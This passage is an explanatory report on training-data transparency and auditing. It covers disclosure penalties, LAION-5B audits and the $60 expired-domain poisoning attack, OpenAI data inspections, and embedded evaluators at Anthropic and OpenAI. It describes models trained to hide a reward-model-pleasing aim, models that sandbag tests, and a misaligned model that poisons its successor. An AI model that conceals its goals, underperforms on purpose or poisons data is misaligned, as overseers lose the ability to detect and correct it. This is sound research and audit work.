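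California's penalties might add up to more than $2,500, the maximum for one violation, because a court decides what counts as a violation. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation. The company had distributed misleading material many thousands of times, and it is unclear how a court would count violations for one inadequate web page. It would take 600,000 maximum penalties to equal the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement.

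That comparison helps explain why a developer might prefer a vague summary. Detail can help a copyright holder or privacy regulator build a case, so Shen and colleagues suggest that breaking a disclosure law may be the rational choice if the penalty is small. Suppose that naming its sources would raise a developer's chance of losing a €1 billion lawsuit by one percentage point, for an expected cost of €10 million. If a vague summary could bring a €300 million fine in Europe, it would be cheaper only if the chance of that fine were below about 3.3%. In California, a single $2,500 penalty would be cheaper than naming the sources, even if the penalty were certain.

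Regulators could change this calculation without raising the maximum fine. A few well-publicised European fines for failing to list websites would probably convince other developers that the risk of being fined is well above 3.3%.

### Whether anyone acts on the information

Shen and colleagues' remaining concern, the *impact gap*, is that accurate disclosures may not change what companies do. Most customers won't read a technical summary, and those who do may find that every good model has the same fault. If all the leading developers train on Common Crawl, a customer worried about poisoned web pages can't avoid the risk by changing supplier.

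Disclosure rules can also lead companies to declare too much. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. AI developers can similarly protect themselves by writing that their data "may include" personal information or copyrighted work. This statement is accurate whether the data contain a lot of such material or none, so it gives careful developers no advantage over careless ones.

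Summaries can still have an effect if a few specialists read them. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else. The Dublin grades are an early example. A company buying a model can ask why its supplier got a C when a small Swiss team got an A, even if the company doesn't understand the template.

### The case for summaries as a first step

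A required summary also gives people something specific to challenge. If a company writes that it does not train on users' conversations, a former employee or a document from a lawsuit can show that the claim is false. Summaries could also help trace errors that enter training data by accident. If developers had named the version of Common Crawl they used, the researchers investigating the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" could have checked whether that version contained it.

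Preparing a summary may matter as much as the summary itself. Johnston suggests that California's legislators may have wanted companies to learn more about their own data. A developer that had never counted its sources would have to count them to answer properly, which would produce new evidence. Small open-source teams have shown that this can be done with few resources, although they had less to fear from competitors and some had planned from the start to be open.

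These benefits depend on which questions regulators ask, and they could easily add better ones. They could ask developers whether they had searched their data for planted documents, which parts they had searched, and what share of test documents the search had caught. The yes-or-no answer could appear in the public summary, with the method kept in the confidential documentation so that attackers would not learn how to evade it. A search that found nothing wouldn't prove that the data were free of poison, but a developer that had never searched would have to say so.

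## LAION-5B and fully open models: what outsiders find when data is published

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web and their captions. This disclosed far more about its data than California or the European Union now requires. Outside researchers later found hateful captions, links to child sexual abuse material and a cheap way for a stranger to replace some of the images. They could not check the private image collections that Google and OpenAI had at the time.

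### What LAION-5B was, and who used it

LAION built the list from Common Crawl, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues explain in *LAION-5B* (2022). LAION's software collected images that had alt-text, the description a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. It then discarded poorly matched pairs using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image. This removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs.

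For each remaining pair, the list gives the image's address, caption and size, its CLIP score, and an automatic estimate of how likely it is to be pornographic. The list doesn't contain the images themselves, so anyone training a model on them has to download them from the original websites.

The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of LAION-5B, which the company Stability AI had helped fund. Google trained the first version of its Imagen generator partly on LAION-400M, an earlier list of about 400 million pairs. Google decided not to release that version after an audit of the list found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI said it did not use LAION's data.

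Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B only for academic research and advised against using it in products without carefully studying the resulting models' biases. But in the same paper they presented Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, as evidence that the dataset was useful.

### Hateful captions, and whether more data made them worse

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. They took 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger one. A language program gave each caption a probability of being hateful, and the researchers calculated a *hate content rate*:

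rate = 100 × (captions scoring above 0.5) / (captions sampled).

The rate of hateful captions was 0.298% in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger one, a rise of about 15%. The researchers report a more cautious 12%, which they got by comparing the top of the smaller set's margin of error with the bottom of the larger set's. At 0.344%, the 2.3 billion English pairs would include about 8 million hateful captions.

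This doesn't prove that size was the cause. LAION had lowered the minimum CLIP score for English pairs from 0.30 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that it may also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. The absolute rates also depend on how the program scores text. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a political headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call partisan rather than hateful. The comparison between the two sets is more reliable than either rate, since the program probably made similar mistakes on both.

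In their audit, Birhane and colleagues also found violent captions about women attached to inoffensive pictures, which LAION's pornography filter had missed because it looked only at images. Users of the dataset could fix this by filtering the captions too, because LAION had published them.

Researchers have since used the open data to connect bias in a dataset with bias in models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people in the entire dataset by apparent gender and ethnicity. It found that the data disproportionately linked men, and people who appeared to be Black or Middle Eastern, with crime. A simple formula based on how often such associations occur in the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP models and Stable Diffusion. Outsiders could not do the same analysis for DeepSeek-R1, because its developer released the model but not the training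 data.

The study also summarises earlier evidence that moving from LAION-400M to the larger English set doubled the gender skew of some models and increased their racial skew. The same change made some smaller models less likely to produce harmful classifications. More data can therefore reduce or increase bias, so researchers have to measure its effect.

### Replacing images for $60

A list of links stays the same after publication, but the websites it points to can change. If the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image with the old caption.

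Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images.

To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for those images. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but each time they sent back an error message instead of an image.

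The researchers tested an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers looked for suitable ones among images on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a newly trained model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter label a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

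Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack. They searched LAION-400M and a smaller dataset for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only clear match was a domain reseller showing advertisements. For LAION-400M they could examine only a sample of the altered domains, so they might have missed a small attack.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every image, so that anyone downloading the dataset could reject images that had changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted it. However, the check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, for example because a website compressed them. By August 2022, 183 million of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed since the dataset's release the year before. A strict check would have discarded nearly half of the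 dataset, although apparently no one had attacked it.

Datasets that contain copies of the material are safer from this attack, but attackers can sometimes tamper with the material just before the publisher copies it. Wikipedia publishes copies of its English articles twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. Someone who edits an article minutes before the software copies it can get false text into the published copy, where it stays even if a volunteer soon corrects the live page.

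### The search for child abuse images

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) set out to measure how much child sexual abuse material LAION-5B linked to. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online harm. US law forbids most researchers to view such images, so he searched for them by their digital fingerprints.

Thiel started with links that LAION's filter had rated most likely to be pornographic. He submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with a database of known abuse images and can recognise resized copies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view the material, checked the matches. Thiel then used the dataset's CLIP data to find images similar to the confirmed ones, and tested those the same way. He also used a classifier designed to detect abuse images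 not yet catalogued.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In an interview with Hendrix (2023), published as *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, he said that about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. He guessed that the true number of such images was two to five times what he had found.

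About one link in 5.8 million led to a confirmed image. An auditor checking links at random would have to examine about 17 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Thiel succeeded because child-protection organisations had spent years compiling fingerprints of known images, and nobody has a comparable list of poisoned documents.

Thiel told Hendrix that, with a child-safety organisation's help, LAION could have used those fingerprints to exclude every known abuse image while assembling the dataset. LAION instead relied mainly on CLIP and a list of keywords. 404 Media found that a LAION engineer had written in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" the filters had caught everything.

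### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. LAION cleaned the data using fingerprints it had computed in early 2023 because of the expired-domain study. It compared them with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and with others from Thiel, and found 2,236 matches without anyone having to open a link.

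LAION (2024) calls this number an upper limit on the links to abuse images that those organisations knew about. That claim is too strong, because LAION's fingerprints match only exact copies and would have missed a resized copy of a known image. The number also leaves out images nobody has catalogued. But it includes many links that had stopped working before Thiel could check them, so it partly fills a gap in his count.

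If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 links, anyone with the old and new lists could have compared them to find the abuse images. LAION therefore also deleted tens of millions of other pairs. Re-LAION-5B still has more than 5 billion pairs, but users now have to state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it.

Changing the list did not affect models that people had already trained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but also wanted "tainted models" withdrawn. The company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from its public page the same week, but people had already made thousands of modified versions of it.

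### The publisher took the blame

Thiel could do his study only because LAION had published its data, as he told Hendrix. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Fortune (2023) notes that Stanford scanned only LAION's dataset. Google had trained its BASIC model on 6.6 billion private pairs, more than LAION-5B contained. Google may have filtered its data better than LAION did, but nobody outside the company could run the same search on it.

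The headlines were therefore about LAION, a small non-profit, while companies with closed datasets faced little scrutiny. LAION complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn an organisation first, as Carlini and colleagues did with all ten datasets.

A developer watching this could reasonably conclude that publishing its data was a mistake. Bryce Westlake, a criminologist, told 404 Media that dataset makers "think it's better that people just don't know". The same incentive discourages developers from searching for poisoned data. Regulators could weaken it by requiring closed developers to run the same checks.

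Publishing a dataset doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. A user reported a suspicious caption in August 2022 and waited seven months for a reply. Thiel's report came 16 months after that complaint. Birhane and colleagues point out that auditing a huge dataset takes more resources than assembling it, and their own team had enough resources to examine only a sample.

### Who else benefits from open data

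The expired-domain attack shows that a published list of links can help poisoners, but fingerprints of the original files stop that attack even when the list is public. The more serious risk is that people looking for abuse images can use the links to find them, and an error in the list may harm victims before anyone corrects it. Checking the linked images against fingerprints of known abuse images before publication would remove most of this danger, and restricting access to identified researchers would reduce the rest.

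Open data also exposes the publisher to copyright claims. A German photographer asked LAION to remove his pictures from its list, and LAION billed him $979 for making an unjustified claim. He sued, and in 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION, finding that German law allows such copying for scientific research. A commercial developer might not have that defence. Openness did benefit the photographer, because he could find his pictures in the list.

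Publishing a model's weights brings separate risks. In *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that open models can help defend against cyberattacks but that criminals can exploit the same abilities. A developer worried about such misuse could still publish its data and keep the weights private.

### What Olmo and Apertus release

A few language-model developers now publish nearly everything. The best known are the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that makes the Olmo models, and a group of Swiss public institutions that makes Apertus.

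| | Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Apertus (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 7 and 32 billion weights | 8 and 70 billion weights |
| Pretraining data | Dolma 3, about 6 trillion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code | 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, all from openly available sources |
| Fine-tuning | Dolci, a collection of datasets | Documented data and methods, and the principles used to align the model |
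| Other material | Training code, logs, copies of the model saved during training, and evaluation tools | Training code, data-preparation scripts, saved copies and evaluation tools |

*Apertus* describes how the Swiss team removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of crawling, even if they did so after the text was collected. The team also changed the training method so that the model would rarely repeat its data word for word. This protects privacy and copyright, but it probably makes the model's answers harder to trace to particular documents. It might also defeat a backdoor scanner that relies on memorised examples.

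New versions of open models aren't always complete at release. When the Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* promised the technical report and saved copies from training "in the coming weeks", so auditors had to wait to study how the model had changed during training.

Researchers can study poisoning by resuming training from a saved copy of a model with poisoned text added to the data, as in the 250-document experiment with Pythia. In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small models for research on how models learn. They have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*), so researchers with modest budgets can use them.

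### Tracing an answer to the training data

Ai2 also offers OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). This tool highlights passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

Searching trillions of tokens quickly requires an index called a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that begins there. Identical passages therefore sit next to each other in the list. The program finds a passage by repeatedly halving the part of the list where it could be. For 6 trillion tokens, this takes about 43 steps.

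*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the program matches an answer to the training data. The program divides the answer into tokens and, starting from each new word, looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It adjusts the ends so that no match breaks off in the middle of a word, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, for example, it matched "Her career took off when she won the 1988" separately from the next words, which were about the Eurovision Song Contest.

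A match between a model's output and a training document shows that the words were in the data, but not that the model got them from that document. Common phrases appear in thousands of places, and a model can also compose a familiar sentence without copying it.

Small changes in wording prevent OLMoTrace from matching text to its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables, and each new name interrupted the match. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens, but it was much worse at ranking the true source first on passages longer than 15 tokens.

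OLMoTrace would be most useful after someone noticed a strange answer. If an Olmo model produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", a user could find the documents that contained it within seconds, whereas the researchers who found it in GPT-3 could only guess at its source. But the tool can't reveal a backdoor that hasn't yet produced an answer, or trace a trait that a model picked up from lists of numbers.

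### What openness has revealed about text datasets

Several of the measurements in earlier sections relied on open text datasets. Graf and colleagues could estimate how often planted comments would reach Dolma 3 because Ai2 had published the data and the filters. Waight and colleagues could count Chinese state media in CulturaX for the same reason. These studies found a route for poisoning and a source of bias, but not an actual attack. Closed models trained on the same sources face the same risks, but outsiders can't examine the filters that determine how much of the material stays in the training data.

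### How capable fully open models are

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model as the strongest fully open one at the time. It came close to Qwen 3 32B, Alibaba's open-weight model of the same size, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Apertus was less competitive, and The Decoder reports that its larger model generally trailed the leading open-weight models at launch. A year later, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times and version 1.5 had narrowed the gap, but Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) still found weaknesses on key tasks.

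Olmo 3 and Apertus are both far behind today's leading closed models. Olmo 3 roughly matched a mid-sized model from the spring of 2025, and the largest companies have made great progress since then. Money probably explains most of the difference, since those companies can afford much larger models and more training. Apertus's developers also excluded some data to respect opt-outs.

Fully open models are good enough for some users. In November 2026, Ai2 announced that Nextcloud, a collaboration platform used by Germany's federal government, had adopted Olmo 3 and given it Nextcloud's highest ethical rating. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* also emphasises that the model runs on consumer hardware. But a company that needs the most capable coding assistant still has to choose one whose training data it can't inspect.

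### What open data cannot settle

Published data may not be exactly what the developer used. LAION-5B consists of links to images, and because links stop working and images change, even an honest developer can't easily show what it trained on. Stability AI said it trained on a filtered subset, but someone who downloads the same subset today will get a different collection of images.

Ai2's datasets contain the text itself, which avoids this problem. But a dishonest developer could remove 250 poisoned documents from a dataset before publishing it, and nobody reading the remaining trillions of tokens would notice they were missing. Finding that the model recites a long passage missing from the published data would be only weak evidence of a deletion, since models can produce text they never trained on. Stronger evidence would have to come from records or cryptographic proofs made during training.

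Even complete published data may contain poison that nobody can recognise. Thiel had fingerprints of the images he was looking for, and Birhane and colleagues had a program that detected hateful language, but an auditor searching Dolma 3 for a backdoor would have no comparable fingerprints or program.

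## Inspection in confidence: a court order, an auditing experiment and resident evaluators

Unlike LAION and Ai2, most developers won't publish their training data, but some have let outsiders see it or other internal material in confidence. Lawyers suing OpenAI have searched its training data under court supervision, and since late 2026 outside evaluators have been working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of what such outsiders can find.

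### Searching OpenAI's data for a lawsuit

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Authors suing OpenAI in California used this right to inspect the company's training data. Under a protocol from September 2024, OpenAI put the data on a computer with no internet connection in a secured room at its San Francisco office. The authors' lawyers and experts had to sign confidentiality agreements, show identification and leave their phones and laptops outside. They could take notes but not copy any training data into them.

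*The New York Times* and the *Daily News*, which were suing OpenAI in New York, searched its training data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that the company provided. Dataconomy (2024) reports that their legal teams spent more than 150 hours searching from 1 November 2024. According to the publishers' letter to the judge, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could not use the files to show where their articles appeared in the training data. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) reports that the publishers said they had lost a week's worth of results.

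The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI disputed their account, saying that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's settings and that no files had been lost. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (2024) reports that the two sides argued before the judge over whether OpenAI had deleted the data or merely reformatted it. On either account, the inspectors depended on the company they were inspecting to preserve their work.

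The publishers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. That would have been cheaper. At an assumed $500 an hour, 150 hours of searching would cost $75,000, and the publishers then had to repeat some of it. But a search by OpenAI would have produced another developer statement for someone else to check.

The public has learned little from these searches because the results are largely confidential, but it has learned more from other evidence in the lawsuits. OpenAI acknowledged that in 2022 it had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3, so no inspector can now examine them. In the authors' case against Anthropic, the judge wrote in 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, a number Anthropic had not volunteered.

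### Why a publisher's search is easier than an auditor's

A newspaper searching training data for its articles already has a copy of each one, so a program can search for a distinctive sentence from each, and a judge can easily understand a match. An auditor looking for poisoned documents doesn't know what they contain. The auditor could list phrases that occur in only a few hundred documents, because a trigger has to be rare, but a web-sized collection probably contains millions of such phrases, including product codes and the names of small businesses.

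The publisher can also succeed with an incomplete search, because finding only half of its articles still proves that OpenAI copied those. But an auditor who finds one set of 250 poisoned documents and misses another leaves a working backdoor in the model.

The law also limits these inspections to evidence relevant to the case, so a newspaper suing over copyright would have little basis for searching the data for backdoors. A company harmed by a backdoor could presumably ask a court for a similar inspection, but only after noticing the harm.

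### Four teams and a model with a secret aim

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a secret aim and asked other researchers to discover it.

The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 faults in these programs, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing the faults, then trained it to exploit most of them. It also began to exploit the rest, which it had seen only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models would score highly, even where users would not want it. The researchers then trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

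Four teams that knew nothing about this training had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the aim. The fourth had only black-box access and failed.

The successful teams tested the model's behaviour and searched the training data for an explanation. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. A team could use a pattern linked to reward models to find the documents about reward models' faults, which explained the model's behaviour.

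A team with only black-box access might have noticed the model adding chocolate to a recipe where it didn't belong, but the team could not look up where the habit came from. It had to work out what dozens of apparently unrelated oddities had in common by questioning a model that researchers had trained not to reveal the connection.

In a follow-up study, the researchers extracted the secret without the training data. They had trained the model to conceal its aim when it answered as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of the conversation. When they made it write a user's message, it gave information about the faults. Microsoft's backdoor scanner uses a similar method to make models output poisoned examples. Ordinary customers of a chatbot usually can't do this, because the service controls the format of the conversation.

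The results are encouraging for audits with inside access, but the experiment was small. Three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37% (0.37<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.05), and a single failure is even weaker evidence about black-box teams in general. The task was also easier than finding a backdoor, because the model's odd behaviour appeared in ordinary use, without a secret trigger, and the training data contained documents that openly described the faults. An attacker would try not to leave such documents.

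### Later tests of human and automated auditors

In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an AI agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of single investigations, and that a system combining the findings of many investigations solved it 42% of the time. If investigations succeed independently, ten of them will include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup>), but somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Today's models are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what automated auditors can now do.

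*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extended this work to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The results complicate the argument for more access, because the AI auditor did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes worked well on their own but helped the auditor less than expected. The comparison covered tools for studying a finished model, so it doesn't show how much the training data would have helped. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than ones that had learned it from example conversations.

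*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes another experiment, which tested auditors on behaviour more like a backdoor. One team trained some of five models to do badly on tests under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Black-box tests failed because the altered models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Probes of the models' activations did somewhat better but also gave misleading results. Further training on a single correct example restored the altered models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

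### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit and unreliable for finding backdoors. One reason is that a developer who knows which tests an auditor will run can change the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Another is that an online service may combine a model with filters, and an outsider can't test the two separately. CrowdStrike avoided this problem with DeepSeek-R1 by testing the downloaded weights.

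Companies have argued the opposite. Casper and colleagues quote Google's 2021 comments on a draft of the EU's AI Act, which said there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and call the claim unsubstantiated. *AuditBench* gives the claim some support for finding a strange behaviour, but not for finding its cause. An auditor needs training data and records to trace a fault to a particular dataset or decision.

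Developers can give auditors more access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy its weights. The developer could provide this through a controlled interface or in a secure room, with contracts to discourage leaks. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing it.

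### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, including training information, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish their conclusions.

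According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

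These terms are better than earlier ones. When METR assessed several companies in early 2026, each company approved what non-public information could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review, though it redacted nothing.

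In November, METR published its first major findings under the closer arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and benchmarks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help its competitors.

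Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but they can't fully judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. An inspection for poisoning could easily leave readers in the same position, since a developer would probably want to redact the names of its data sources and the details of its filters.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's general description of their access, which can include source code, saved copies of models, and "training and evaluation data", depending on each assessment's needs. The table summarises the arrangements.

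| Assessor | What it will assess | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and saved copies from training, relevant training data, test results, and records of suspicious behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably the company's monitoring systems | Samples of saved copies, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
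| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Problems that show up in a model's internal workings during training | Model internals |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

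Transluce has a shorter pilot of six weeks, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see some of what the evaluators couldn't check.

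Other researchers told NPR that these arrangements fall short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

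The restrictions on conversations would matter in an investigation of poisoning, because an employee who suspected a colleague of tampering with a filter would probably be reluctant to say so if the company would hear about the conversation first.

### Whether anyone is looking for poison or backdoors

In the published descriptions, no evaluator has the task of searching pretraining data for planted documents, looking for secret triggers or measuring dataset bias. Apollo's work comes closest, because Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' control, and its terms explicitly cover relevant training data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to "poison its successor". Evaluators looking for this might find poison from another source, but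 they could easily miss a document that a stranger had posted on the web.

METR's work at OpenAI could reveal a hidden behaviour if it appeared in the training transcripts. If nobody had typed the trigger during training, the transcripts would look normal. Goodfire might notice something unusual in the model's internal workings, although nobody has shown that inspecting them reliably finds a dormant backdoor in a leading model.

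Even with full access to the data, a small team could read very little of it. If all six of Apollo's staff spent their four months reading, at three minutes a document, they would read about 77,000 documents. In the earlier example of 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, they would have only a 7% chance of drawing at least one of the poisoned ones.

Resident evaluators could more easily find out whether the developer had looked for poisoned data. They could ask the staff responsible, read the code for the filters, and check who could change it. They could also use a program to count the languages and sources in a sample of the data. Within a few weeks, they could learn whether the developer was withholding evidence about its data or had never gathered it, which outsiders can't tell from its public silence. They could then publish the answer without naming any of the data sources.

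For that to happen, the question has to be within their scope. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four priority areas for outside assessments and seven principles for assessors in September. A company that defines an assessment can leave out a question without refusing to answer it. METR's broad access at Anthropic might allow it to investigate poisoning, but its published work there has covered other risks.

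### Independence and capture

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify auditors with such ties.

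Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

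An evaluator that refuses payment still faces pressure to be friendly, because if it offends a company it may lose its access and much of its reason to exist. The best evidence that METR can resist this pressure is that it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One disagreement doesn't prove independence, but a captured evaluator could easily have used the privacy of the underlying evidence as an excuse to stay quiet.

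Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there by invitation. Public authorities could provide the missing legal authority. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and run its own evaluations, and *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support resident evaluators, including their funding and independence.

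Legal authority wouldn't settle what the inspectors should measure. Martino Lena argues that regulators still rely heavily on definitions chosen by the companies. For example, a company could run a filter for garbled text and report that it had "screened its data for poisoning". An inspector who checked only whether that statement was true would have to accept it.

### The risk of a leak

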